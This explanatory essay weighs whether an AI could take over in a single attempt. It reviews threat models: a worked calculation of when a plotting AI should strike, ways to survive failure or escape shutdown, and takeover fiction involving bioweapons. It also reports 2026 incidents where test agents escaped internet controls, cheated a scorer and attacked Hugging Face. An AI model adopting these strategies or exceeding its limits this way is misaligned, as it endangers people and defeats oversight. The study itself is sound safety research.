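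Teams with a shared goal provide better evidence. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, each made up of a project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Anthropic model, and none had a reason to work against the others. They did not share their private reasoning, so they could learn what the others were doing only from messages and shared files.

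In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than those of a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and five or less for the two least capable. In a second task, to build a news recommender without too much misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. So there was no clear trend in how well the models coordinated as they became more capable.

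Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would miss sick patients or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but much less of the gap in the news task. Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. The teams did much better when one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work, and the manager also wrote a shared document on safety.

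The experiment measured which of two conflicting goals the teams sacrificed, not how well they could carry out a plan, so it does not show that AI copies are bad at working together. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that organisations of AI agents were more effective than single agents, though less aligned. Srinivasan and colleagues do show that removing mistrust leaves other coordination problems. In a takeover, hundreds of copies might each finish their own task while none checked that the parts worked together. That seems fairly easy to prevent, since appointing a leader helped even today's models. Errors that every copy shared would be harder to prevent, and no arrangement of copies would remove the friction in the human institutions they were trying to control.

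### Friction on the other side

The defenders have to cope with friction too. In June 1967 a Jordanian radar station detected the Israeli aircraft and sent Egypt a coded warning. The Egyptians had changed their codes the day before without telling the Jordanians, so the warning was useless. Governments facing an AI takeover would have to work out what was happening, agree on it and act together, with little practice and probably with unreliable communications.

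An attacker can choose a moment when the defenders are unprepared. This is a large advantage, but its value depends on how much of the plan has to succeed. If an AI's plan fails unless every part works, the defenders can be slow and confused almost everywhere and still stop it, but if the AI needs only one of several attacks to work, they have to stop every attack.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses history to argue that a small force can exploit this kind of confusion. Kokotajlo, in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, describes three European commanders of the early 1500s who defeated much larger powers:

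| Commander | European force | Time taken | Local help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, against the Aztecs | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | 2 years | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors in the final assault |
| Francisco Pizarro, against the Incas | 168 at first | 40 years to complete control | Inca generals and a puppet emperor |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, in the Indian Ocean | Usually about 1,000 | 7 years | Allies from local conflicts |

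None of them knew much about the places they attacked, and none had an overwhelming advantage in weapons. Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo thinks the Europeans won through a moderate lead in technology and better strategy and diplomacy, and that an AI might need no more. Some readers replied that the Europeans won in the Americas mainly because of disease. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed their emperor and fled the capital, that it also killed his allies, and that plague played no part in Afonso's success.

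The cases are good evidence that an attacker need not start out stronger than everyone else combined, but poor evidence that a takeover can succeed in one stroke. Cortés fought his way out of the Aztec capital with heavy losses and took most of a year to come back. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor at their first meeting. That is about as close to a single decisive stroke as history offers, yet the Incas later wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and resistance continued until 1572.

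The conquerors also relied overwhelmingly on native allies. Kokotajlo, in the discussion below a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, puts their share of Cortés's army at 98%. These allies had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs and did not expect the Spanish to end up ruling them too. An AI might also find human allies by helping one country or faction against another, but winning them over would take time, and they might learn what it was planning.

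Kokotajlo attributes the Europeans' cunning to previous experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been capturing ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century. An AI attempting the first takeover would have no such experience. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this, but the three conquests can't show that it would.

In the later talk, he describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which a small force wins one contest, gains allies and uses them in the next. This method works well amid chaos and friction because the attacker never has to predict very far ahead and can learn from each step. But other people can also learn along the way, and an AI that followed Cortés's example would have to survive repeated setbacks while its opponents still had time to shut it down.

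## When a single attempt would be made, and what failure would teach

The sixth premise of the sceptical argument is that an AI would get only one attempt, because failure would prevent it from ever taking over. Cortés, by contrast, lost the Aztec capital and came back to take it. If the premise is right, the AI would have to choose its moment carefully.

### Waiting or acting

An AI that waits can gather resources and improve its plan. But it can't wait forever, as the pseudonymous writer titotal points out in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024). People might discover the plan or shut the AI down for some other reason, or an AI with different goals might take over first.

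Suppose the AI values only success, so it minds failing no more than being shut down while it waits. Let *p*₀ be the chance that an attempt would work now, *p*₁ the chance that it would work later, and *s* the chance that the AI will still be able to act by then. It does better to act now if

*p*₀ > *s* × *p*₁

In an invented example, an attempt today has a 10% chance of working, and each year of preparation adds ten percentage points. Each year also brings a 30% risk that something ends the AI's chances, so *s* is 0.7. The AI should wait today, because 10% is less than 0.7 × 20%, or 14%. After a year it should still wait, because 20% is less than 0.7 × 30%, or 21%. After two years it should act, because 30% is more than 0.7 × 40%, or 28%.

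The table gives the AI's overall chance of taking over for different waits, and adds a case where the yearly risk is only 10%:

| Years of waiting | Chance that the attempt works | Overall chance, 10% yearly risk | Overall chance, 30% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 14% |
| 2 | 30% | 24% | 15% |
| 3 | 40% | 29% | 14% |
| 5 | 60% | 35% | 10% |
| 8 | 90% | 39% | 5% |

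At the higher risk, the AI's best choice is an attempt it thinks has a 70% chance of failing. An AI might therefore try a one-shot plan that it expects to go badly if waiting looked worse, which weakens the sceptics' conclusion that such an AI would not try. Closer supervision cuts the AI's best overall chance of success from 39% to 15%, but also leads to earlier and less prepared attempts.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's AI stays hidden until it is nearly certain to win. Waiting makes sense if its chances are rising fast. An AI that expected its chance of winning to rise from 10% to 99% within a week would wait if it had more than about a 10% chance of surviving the week. In a slow takeoff, an AI would have more reason to gamble.

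An AI with other values would choose differently. If it also cared about the work it was doing for people, it would want better odds before putting that work at risk. If it expected later models to share its goals, it could leave the attempt to them. But if it expected its developers to retrain it and change its goals, waiting would look more dangerous.

### Why the first attempt tends to come too early

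The wait-or-act condition assumes that the AI knows its chances of success. titotal asks what would happen if many AIs had to guess theirs, and calls the answer the "Leeroy Jenkins principle", after a player in an online game who charges in before his team is ready.

In titotal's model, a thousand AIs plot separately. Each estimates how many years of preparation it needs for, say, an 80% chance of victory, and attacks when that time is up. The correct answer is ten years, which is also the average estimate. The standard deviation is two years, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between eight and twelve. Yet the first attempt most often comes after about 3.8 years, and it never came anywhere near ten in titotal's simulations.

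This happens because only the lowest estimate determines when the first attempt comes. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the lowest of a thousand is almost certainly far too low. Similarly, when companies bid for an oil field, the winner has usually overestimated its value, even if the bidders' valuations are right on average.

If *N* AIs make independent estimates, the chance that none of them acts too early is (1/2)ᴺ. With ten AIs, the chance is about one in a thousand, and titotal finds that the first attempt most often comes after 7.5 years. With three AIs, the chance is one in eight. titotal thinks the chance that one of the three makes an attempt four or more years too early is also about one in eight, but it is about 7% when calculated from the model's own numbers.

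In another version, developers release models one after another over five years. As the models improve, the preparation they need falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of their estimates falls from three years to one. In 10,000 runs, the median first attempt came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years too early. Weaker models tended to make the first attempt because they were released earlier.

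The AIs can also win, as they did when titotal spread the releases over 50 years. Over that period, the preparation time fell from 100 years to one and the standard deviation from ten years to 0.1. Even the overconfident early models planned to prepare for so many decades that later models overtook them, and these waited until they were ready to attack. When titotal cut the initial preparation time to 70 years, the first attempt was premature again.

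titotal warns against taking any of these numbers as predictions. The model also gives only the timing of an attempt, not its chance of working. If an AI's chance of victory rose steadily to 80% over ten years, an attempt after 3.8 years would still have about a 30% chance. People would defeat five such attempts in a row only about 17% of the time, unless they learned something from the early ones.

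A failed attempt could also trigger other attempts. Once it had alerted people, every AI still in hiding would be less likely to survive a long wait, so more of them would do better to act at once. For this reason, titotal expects failures to set off clusters of attempts.

### How far the model depends on its assumptions

The model treats each AI's error as independent, which is doubtful when developers run thousands of copies of the same AI. If errors shared by all thousand AIs accounted for 90% of the variance in their estimates, the first attempt would come after about eight years on average, instead of about three and a half. If the AIs shared every error, they would act like a single AI, which would be as likely to wait too long as to act too soon. They would also all attack together, so the first attempt could be far larger than one AI could manage alone.

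The effect also shrinks if few AIs are plotting. titotal doubts that there would be as few as three, since successive versions of a model count separately. If nearly every AI had bad goals, some would probably give themselves away early. If hardly any did, there would be few warnings, but people would have many trustworthy AIs to help them.

titotal accepts that the model would fail in a very fast takeoff, because an AI could go from harmless to unstoppable before any AI made a premature attempt. But titotal thinks such a takeoff is extremely unlikely. Even if one were coming, AIs not yet capable of starting it might already have tried to take over and failed.

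titotal argues that even if most AIs would wait until they were 99.999% sure of winning, it takes only one less cautious AI to make an attempt sooner. The wait-or-act condition strengthens this argument, because an AI that expected its developer to replace it tomorrow would have almost nothing to lose by trying first. More sensible AIs might band together to stop the reckless ones, but titotal points out that they could not be sure of each other's good sense, and people might discover the group.

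Yudkowsky's story is close to a fast takeoff in which one company runs copies of a single model, and titotal's argument has little force there. The argument is much more persuasive if several companies release many different models over several years.

### Would people heed a warning?

A warning shot is a failed or limited harmful act by an AI that alerts people to the danger in time to respond. titotal expects people to respond strongly, as they did to the September 11 attacks and to Chernobyl, which held back nuclear power for decades despite a surprisingly low death toll.

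Yudkowsky and Soares are much less hopeful in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), another answer on their book's website. They say a superintelligence doesn't make clumsy attempts that people can stop at the last moment, so any disaster people survive will probably involve a much weaker AI. Developers could blame the people who misused it, or argue that a smarter AI would have avoided the mistake. titotal also expects weaker AIs to make the first attempts, so the disagreement is mainly about whether people would see a weak AI's failure as evidence about stronger ones.

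Yudkowsky and Soares also think developers couldn't learn enough from a failure to fix its cause. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes and redesign it. AI developers usually train a model until its bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

COVID-19 is their example of a wasted warning. Whether or not the virus came from a laboratory, they say, the possibility should have been enough to make governments ban the riskiest virus research, but governments didn't ban it. They also cite the American invasion of Iraq, which followed September 11 partly because some officials already wanted it. They conclude that a small AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government had prepared for one beforehand.

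A warning also has to persuade people who start out unconvinced. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, quotes the writer Gwern's remark that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". An incident that frightens one person may look like a small bug to another. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would have raised sceptics' estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%. The sceptics may have assumed that the public would react strongly enough to prevent anything worse, though the post's writer doesn't find this convincing.

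### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an improvised message board to help each other cheat on a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

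They had soon found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of those who explained why they joined the attack wanted to learn how to fool the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents were trying to pass a test, not to take over, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was still alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she compares the incident with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, and her impression is that it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that a similar group of agents could hide inside an AI company, recruit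 newer models and gradually gain control of the company's work. Cooperation and persistence would help agents pursue almost any goal, but these agents showed no sign of wanting power for its own sake.

The incident also bears on titotal's assumption that errors are independent. About 95% of the activity came from a single model, and many of its agents had the same false belief about the scorer. Being copies was not the only reason they shared it, because they had also read the same paper and spread the belief through their messages. But OpenAI found that some of the agents read the message board, decided that the others were acting unethically and refused to join in.

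By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents doing things that their developers had not authorised and would not have wanted, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. One agent took 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission, and another paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. These agents were also going too far in pursuit of a task, not trying to seize power. Most of the cases happened in May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. A warning that late would be of little use against an AI that needed only a few weeks.

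OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that its largest planned training run stayed on hold. It responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and during that pause it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent and that the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". In Congress, two members introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and cited the Hugging Face incident, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*.

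Writers disagreed about how much difference the incidents would make. In July, Mowshowitz had written in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that "we have become numb to all this". *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* agrees that most of society has yet to wake up, but suggests that the attack "might well be the jolt society needs".

Pausing the most advanced training was a much stronger response than the shrug Yudkowsky and Soares had described a year earlier. OpenAI also looked for causes and found that training had rewarded some kinds of cheating, that many of the test's problems may have been impossible, and that the monitors that could have caught the agents were not running on the test. This is closer to NASA's investigation than Yudkowsky and Soares expected, though it explains the conditions that encouraged the behaviour better than it explains what happened inside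 the model.

The outside inquiry was narrower. Readers discussing it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained that the investigators could examine only one week of activity and could not use the main model. The September pause lasted only 11 days. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

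### One system's failure

The agents survived an early setback in July because people did not understand what they were seeing. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the unauthorised messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how important this was. Their repairs unintentionally wiped out the message board. By 8 July, agents had built another, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

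After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests and traced what had happened. It deactivated and encrypted the main model and barred its researchers from using it. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model responsible for roughly 5% of the activity, stayed in use, and METR relied on it to read through the records of the attack.

An AI could also survive a failed attempt if people did not find every copy of it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very robust, and expected this to change substantially within months.

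Later AIs can also learn from a failure if they can read reports about it. One reader of the investigation worried that by locking the model away, OpenAI had taught future AIs to avoid getting caught. People therefore have to learn faster than later AIs do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that different AIs make ten attempts, each with a 10% chance of success. If nobody learns anything, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If people learn enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance of success, the overall chance falls to about 19%. If AIs learn faster than people, it could be higher than 65%.

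The sixth premise is therefore plausible for a single system whose attempt people recognise, provided they can find and shut down all its copies. An AI whose goals no other AI shares would have good reason to treat its attempt as its only one. But its failure would not prevent a different AI from trying later, and these attempts could add up to the kind of loss of control that Carlsmith calls long-term correlation. One failure would end the danger from AI in general only if it led people to stop building systems that might try again or to make such systems safe.

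## Takeover paths that need little new invention

The sceptical argument assumes that a rapid takeover needs more power than existing tools give, and that the extra power must come from an unprecedented invention. Some of the writers most worried about AI takeover reject one or both of these premises. Even Luuk, whose model of slow testing supports the sceptics, leaves open two fast routes that need no new physical weapon. One is purely digital and might use discoveries like the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

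### Three hundred million workers

In a 2022 Cold Takes essay, Holden Karnofsky repeats the standard argument about superpowers and then sets it aside. He supposes instead that AIs are only about as capable as skilled people, can do whatever a person could do from a computer at home, and work together, for whatever reason, to overthrow humanity. He thinks they could still win because there would be so many of them.

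Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky adapts figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, on the assumption that human-level AI arrives around 2036. Training takes 10³⁰ calculations, and one copy then needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power that went into training could therefore run the AI for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 317 million years. That is enough for roughly 300 million copies to work for a year each. They would outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than 100 to one, and would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run on less computing power, so their numbers might soon reach the billions.

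These AI workers would have nowhere safe to run, because people who realised what was happening could attack or switch off the few places that house most of the servers. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would need an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and factories without interference. Human allies might rent it for them, in return for money or under threat, and it would officially belong to people. Or the AIs might deceive the company that runs them, appearing to work hard while using its servers for their own plans. A headquarters might eventually have enough weapons and human supporters that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

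In this account, the AIs don't need new weapons to take over. They might develop some, but they might also build overwhelming amounts of ordinary military equipment, or hack the computers that control other people's equipment.

Even if each copy needed ten times as much computing power as estimated, there would still be more than ten copies for every member of the US armed forces. It is harder to show that this workforce could secure a headquarters. Karnofsky says a large population of AIs would probably find some way to protect itself from shutdown, and he gives examples, but they don't establish that any of these methods would work. He also assumes that the AIs would coordinate, which even the small teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied had trouble doing.

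Most steps in a plan like this can fail without ruining the whole. If one potential ally refuses or a bank freezes one account, the AIs can try another. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents in which people catch AIs causing trouble and the world goes on using them, and the incidents of 2026 have followed that pattern so far. He compares the AIs to people living under a government they hate, who avoid hopeless attacks until they see a chance to rise up together. The uprising would still be a first attempt, with the same friction as any other, but it would not also depend on an untested machine.

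### Duller ways to win

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion from the order in which abilities are likely to appear. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, he accepts that Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario would happen if somebody were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it. But he expects AI to improve step by step, so that before any system could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, slightly weaker systems would already have either killed people in "more boring ways" or transformed human research.

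In the first case, the takeover comes before the invention. In the second, an AI that can design nanotechnology appears in a world that already has advanced AI and much better technology, so its lead over everyone else is smaller. Either way, Yudkowsky's combination of a nearly ordinary world and a single AI that secretly holds an overwhelming advantage is unlikely. The argument depends on steady progress. If an AI could jump from moderately useful to vastly superhuman within days, nobody would have time to use the systems in between.

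Christiano also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities for long. If developers keep training models to do impressive things, the training will work against any model that holds back. So by the time an AI could develop nanotechnology, people would have seen earlier systems do something only slightly less impressive. This argument applies to abilities that developers train and can score. It gives much less assurance about an AI's aims, because an AI could do brilliant work to keep people's trust.

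He expects early advanced AIs to learn from smaller tasks with quick feedback, and then combine those skills in large projects that at first involve many people. This matters for the third premise of the sceptical argument. An AI that took part in such projects would not need to invent a technology without tests, because people would have paid for the tests and watched them, without knowing what the AI intended to do with the result.

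Christiano is still not confident that people would see a takeover coming, and he thinks there is a good chance of an abrupt "coup" in which AI systems permanently take power with little opportunity for resistance. He thinks Yudkowsky may be right that the seizure would be sudden, but wrong about the years leading up to it.

### Three stories from 2025

Several writers published detailed takeover stories in 2025, and the best known rely much less on a single invention than Yudkowsky's earlier stories did. One of them appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

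Sable, the AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, belongs to a fictional company called Galvanic. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable first influences its own training so that later copies will cooperate with each other and hide what they can do. It then steals a copy of itself and gets computers to run it on. Over the next two months, its copies earn and steal money, befriend lonely people, and gain access to robots and laboratories. After another three months, it worries mainly that someone else will build a competing AI, and it starts to sabotage rival companies.

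Sable fears that a competitor will emerge from one of the military laboratories still out of its reach, so it decides to weaken humanity without destroying the industry it depends on. It releases a biological weapon, and people turn to its copies for treatment. Within six months a tenth of the world's population is dead, and the shortage of workers ends resistance to automation. Robots gradually replace the people who die. Sable learns to redesign its own mind only after three years. It then becomes a superintelligence and develops nanotechnology, which takes it about a week.

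Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, which is why the middle of the book is long. They still think Sable could plausibly have gone straight from its first night of work to superintelligence.

Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis on its first night but chooses not to, because "that would earn Sable more attention than it wants" (quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). This directly conflicts with Christiano's view of training. When a real model became able to help prove the hypothesis in 2026, it did so and its developer published the proof. That fits Christiano's view, though an AI that had successfully hidden an ability would leave no such record.

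Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues tell a more political story in *AI 2027* (2025). It has two endings. In the one where the AI race continues, a company called OpenBrain finds evidence that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it, and a whistleblower tells the press. A committee of company and government representatives still votes 6–4 to keep using the model, because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests.

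By December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but it chooses ordinary lobbying and office politics instead because people could still "pull the plug". Kokotajlo and colleagues say this part of the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. During 2028, the United States and China let their AIs run special economic zones, where highly paid human workers build robot factories under AI instruction. The two countries' AIs secretly make a deal. They wait until mid-2030, when robots can do everything the AIs need, before killing nearly everyone with biological weapons and drones.

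In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, Clymer (2025) imagines an AI called U3 that emerges from repeated self-improvement and automates its developer's research. Some people worry about what U3 is thinking, but the company ignores them because of commercial and geopolitical competition. U3 behaves cooperatively while it develops its own goals, and it secretly gains control of its creators' computer systems.

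| Story | What the AI must invent | How long it prepares | Chances to correct mistakes | What it needs from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | A biological weapon, then a way to redesign itself, then nanotechnology | At least 5 months before the pandemic, 3 years before superintelligence | Many while hidden, but it cannot take back the pandemic | Money, computers and laboratories, then labour until robots take over |
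| *AI 2027*, race ending | A successor that shares its goals, then better robots and weapons | Nearly 3 years | Many, with less danger from each mistake as its power grows | Trust, legal authority, investment and factory labour |
| Clymer | A far more powerful version of itself | About 2 years for the whole story | Some, for as long as it appears cooperative | Its developer's computers, and leaders who ignore warnings |

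All three AIs still have to invent something. For Sable and Agent-4, the hardest early problem is building a more capable mind that keeps the same goals, which is the alignment problem from the AI's side. Sable cannot solve it for three years. Agent-4 solves it in about two months, with 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed. The research is digital, so an AI can test ideas on small models and discard the failures. Even so, it is an enormous assumption that an AI could solve this problem, since people have not.

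The irreversible step comes at different points in the two scenarios. Sable releases its weapon while it still needs human industry, so a pandemic that didn't spread or kill as planned could have destroyed Sable too. This is the kind of one-shot step that sceptics doubt, even though the weapon is a familiar type. The AIs in *AI 2027* attack only after they control the factories, armies and governments. Their final attack is just as untried, but they could probably survive its failure. People lose any realistic chance of regaining control about two and a half years before that attack.

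### Power stations and chip plants

In reply to Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario, AI Impacts argues that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI which killed everyone at once in a world like today's would also destroy itself. People run the power stations that supply its electricity and make the parts that keep the grid working. The specialised chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Only a few companies can do each step. Much of what their engineers know is not written down, and newcomers learn it by working alongside them.

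A superintelligence might be able to learn all this, but it could not be sure it had succeeded without trying. AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The third and fourth premises of the sceptical argument therefore also apply to an AI that uses an existing kind of weapon, because it would still have to test its supply chain even though it has no invention to test.

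Before an AI could rule a world without people, it would need a robotic infrastructure that can supply power, make chips and build more machines. Without nanotechnology, that infrastructure would consist of ordinary robots and factories that people can see.

A defender of the quick path might say that the AI could run on what people left behind. Solar panels last for decades, and homes and data centres are full of usable chips. A few robots could salvage parts, build cruder robots and slowly rebuild a full industry. The AI Impacts essay overlooks partial solutions like these, as one reader complained. For example, an AI that used a tenth of its chips at a time and stored the rest might make the supply last about ten times as long.

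Salvage would give the AI some room for error, since nobody would be left to fight it and it could retry failed repairs. But it would have to rebuild an industrial economy from scrap, using robots that might become less precise with each generation. It would also have to start before its batteries, motors and panels wore out. Even an AI confident enough to stake its existence on this would need a very strong reason not to wait for better robots.

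The stories of 2025 contain a better answer, which is to keep people working. AI Impacts argues that enslaving or persuading everyone with the relevant skills would be much harder for an AI than winning over a small, carefully chosen group. But power engineers and chip makers already do these jobs for wages, so an AI that paid them, or gave their managers good advice, would not have to persuade them of anything unusual. If it supervised their work closely, as Agent-5 does through phones and smart glasses, it could also learn skills that nobody had written down.

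The AI could also build its robots openly. Companies would buy machines that saved them money, and governments would want the growth. People would notice an AI learning to run a chip plant, as AI Impacts says, but they might well see it as a successful product. The tests would then be public, well funded and repeatable. This answers the third premise about as well as anything could, as long as the AI can wait.

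Or the AI might not care about surviving. AI Impacts concedes that its argument would fail against such an AI, but adds that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power. That is reasonable under the usual argument for power-seeking, but it doesn't cover an AI that could achieve its goal before the electricity failed, or one that misjudged how long it could last. AI Impacts itself points out that some people kill others and then themselves.

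### Rivals only slightly behind

The AI would also have to deal with competitors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether any level of AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone below it. In their example, AI at level 30 might dominate a world at level 15 but would not necessarily dominate a rival at level 29. The advantage may depend on the size of the lead, and a large lead could be hard to get.

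Their first reason, drawn from earlier work by Ding and Dafoe, is that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. An AI can improve a design overnight, but someone still has to manufacture it, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. Rivals can also steal the leader's model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand the most determined efforts of powerful states. A state that expected to lose everything might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

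Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't think any of this is conclusive. AI might help companies secure their systems, and better algorithms might still let the leader get far ahead.

Much depends here on factories that can build more factories. In *AI 2027*, the special zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. At that constant rate, it would take more than 400 years to make one for each of the world's roughly five billion working-age people. If output doubled every year, it would take less than nine years. An AI would need far fewer robots than that to run its own supply chain.

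Kokotajlo and colleagues think a fully robotic economy could double in about a year, compared with around 20 years for today's economy. They note that a car factory produces about its own weight in cars in less than a year. This gives their estimate some support, but the factory buys steel, electronics and machine tools from thousands of other businesses, and a robotic economy would have to reproduce those too.

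The doubts about close rivals were written about states and don't fully apply to an AI that wants power for itself. For example, model theft would narrow the gap between two countries, but if the stolen model were secretly hostile, both countries would then be running it. The two copies might not cooperate, since Payne found that copies playing opposing leaders fought each other.

The AIs in these stories also find ways to deal with competitors. Sable sabotages its rivals. The American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* have different goals, but they agree to replace themselves with a jointly built successor that serves them both. In AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the leading company has two American competitors only one month behind, which the project thought was closer to the real state of the industry. With more competitors,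 sabotage is harder and AIs have more parties to bring into any deal.

Karnofsky replies most directly to the idea that rivals would keep each other in check. He argues that a balance of power protects people only if some of the powerful parties are on their side. If the AIs of every company and country had more in common with each other than with humans, their combined strength would be what matters. Close rivals are therefore a real obstacle to a single AI acting alone, but much less of one to the takeover by coordination that Carlsmith describes.

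### More time for both sides

An AI that does without a new weapon no longer has to make an unprecedented invention work at the first attempt, but it has to prepare for longer. Writers disagree widely about how much longer. Christiano thinks AI would go from only doing research to controlling robots everywhere in less than a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues allow nearly three years from the first signs of trouble to the final attack, and Sokolsky allowed at least 30 years to replace human workers.

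A longer plan gives people more opportunities to discover it. But it also gives them time to become dependent on the AI, so a later discovery might change nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a 3% chance each month of finding out what the AI is doing and stopping it. In the middle column of this table, that chance stays constant. In the last column, it halves every year because people find it harder to manage without the AI.

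| Length of preparation | AI's chance of getting through, constant risk | AI's chance of getting through, risk halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 99% | 99% |
| 1 year | 69% | 69% |
| 33 months | 37% | 54% |
| 30 years | about 0.002% | 48% |

An AI that faces a constant risk of being caught will almost certainly be caught if it waits long enough. If the risk falls quickly enough, almost all the danger to the AI comes in the first few years, and it can then take as long as it likes. *AI 2027* describes a falling risk. People find good evidence against Agent-4 in the first weeks and come within two votes of acting on it, but a year later the few who remain suspicious are ridiculed.

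People could lose control to AI by depending on it, without any seizure of power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish intelligence from the resources and authority that turn it into influence. A moderately capable AI that approves loans or directs a power grid may affect more lives than a brilliant one that only answers questions. They describe a route in which people hand over important decisions, lose real influence, and finally have no realistic way to regain it. They add that handing over decisions does not establish such an outcome, and that nobody has shown that moderately capable systems could bring it about.

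An off switch may also be of little use by then, because a government might have the legal right to shut an AI down but no acceptable way to keep essential services going without it. Independent backups would make that decision easier, but somebody would have to pay for them during the years when the AI seemed to be working well.
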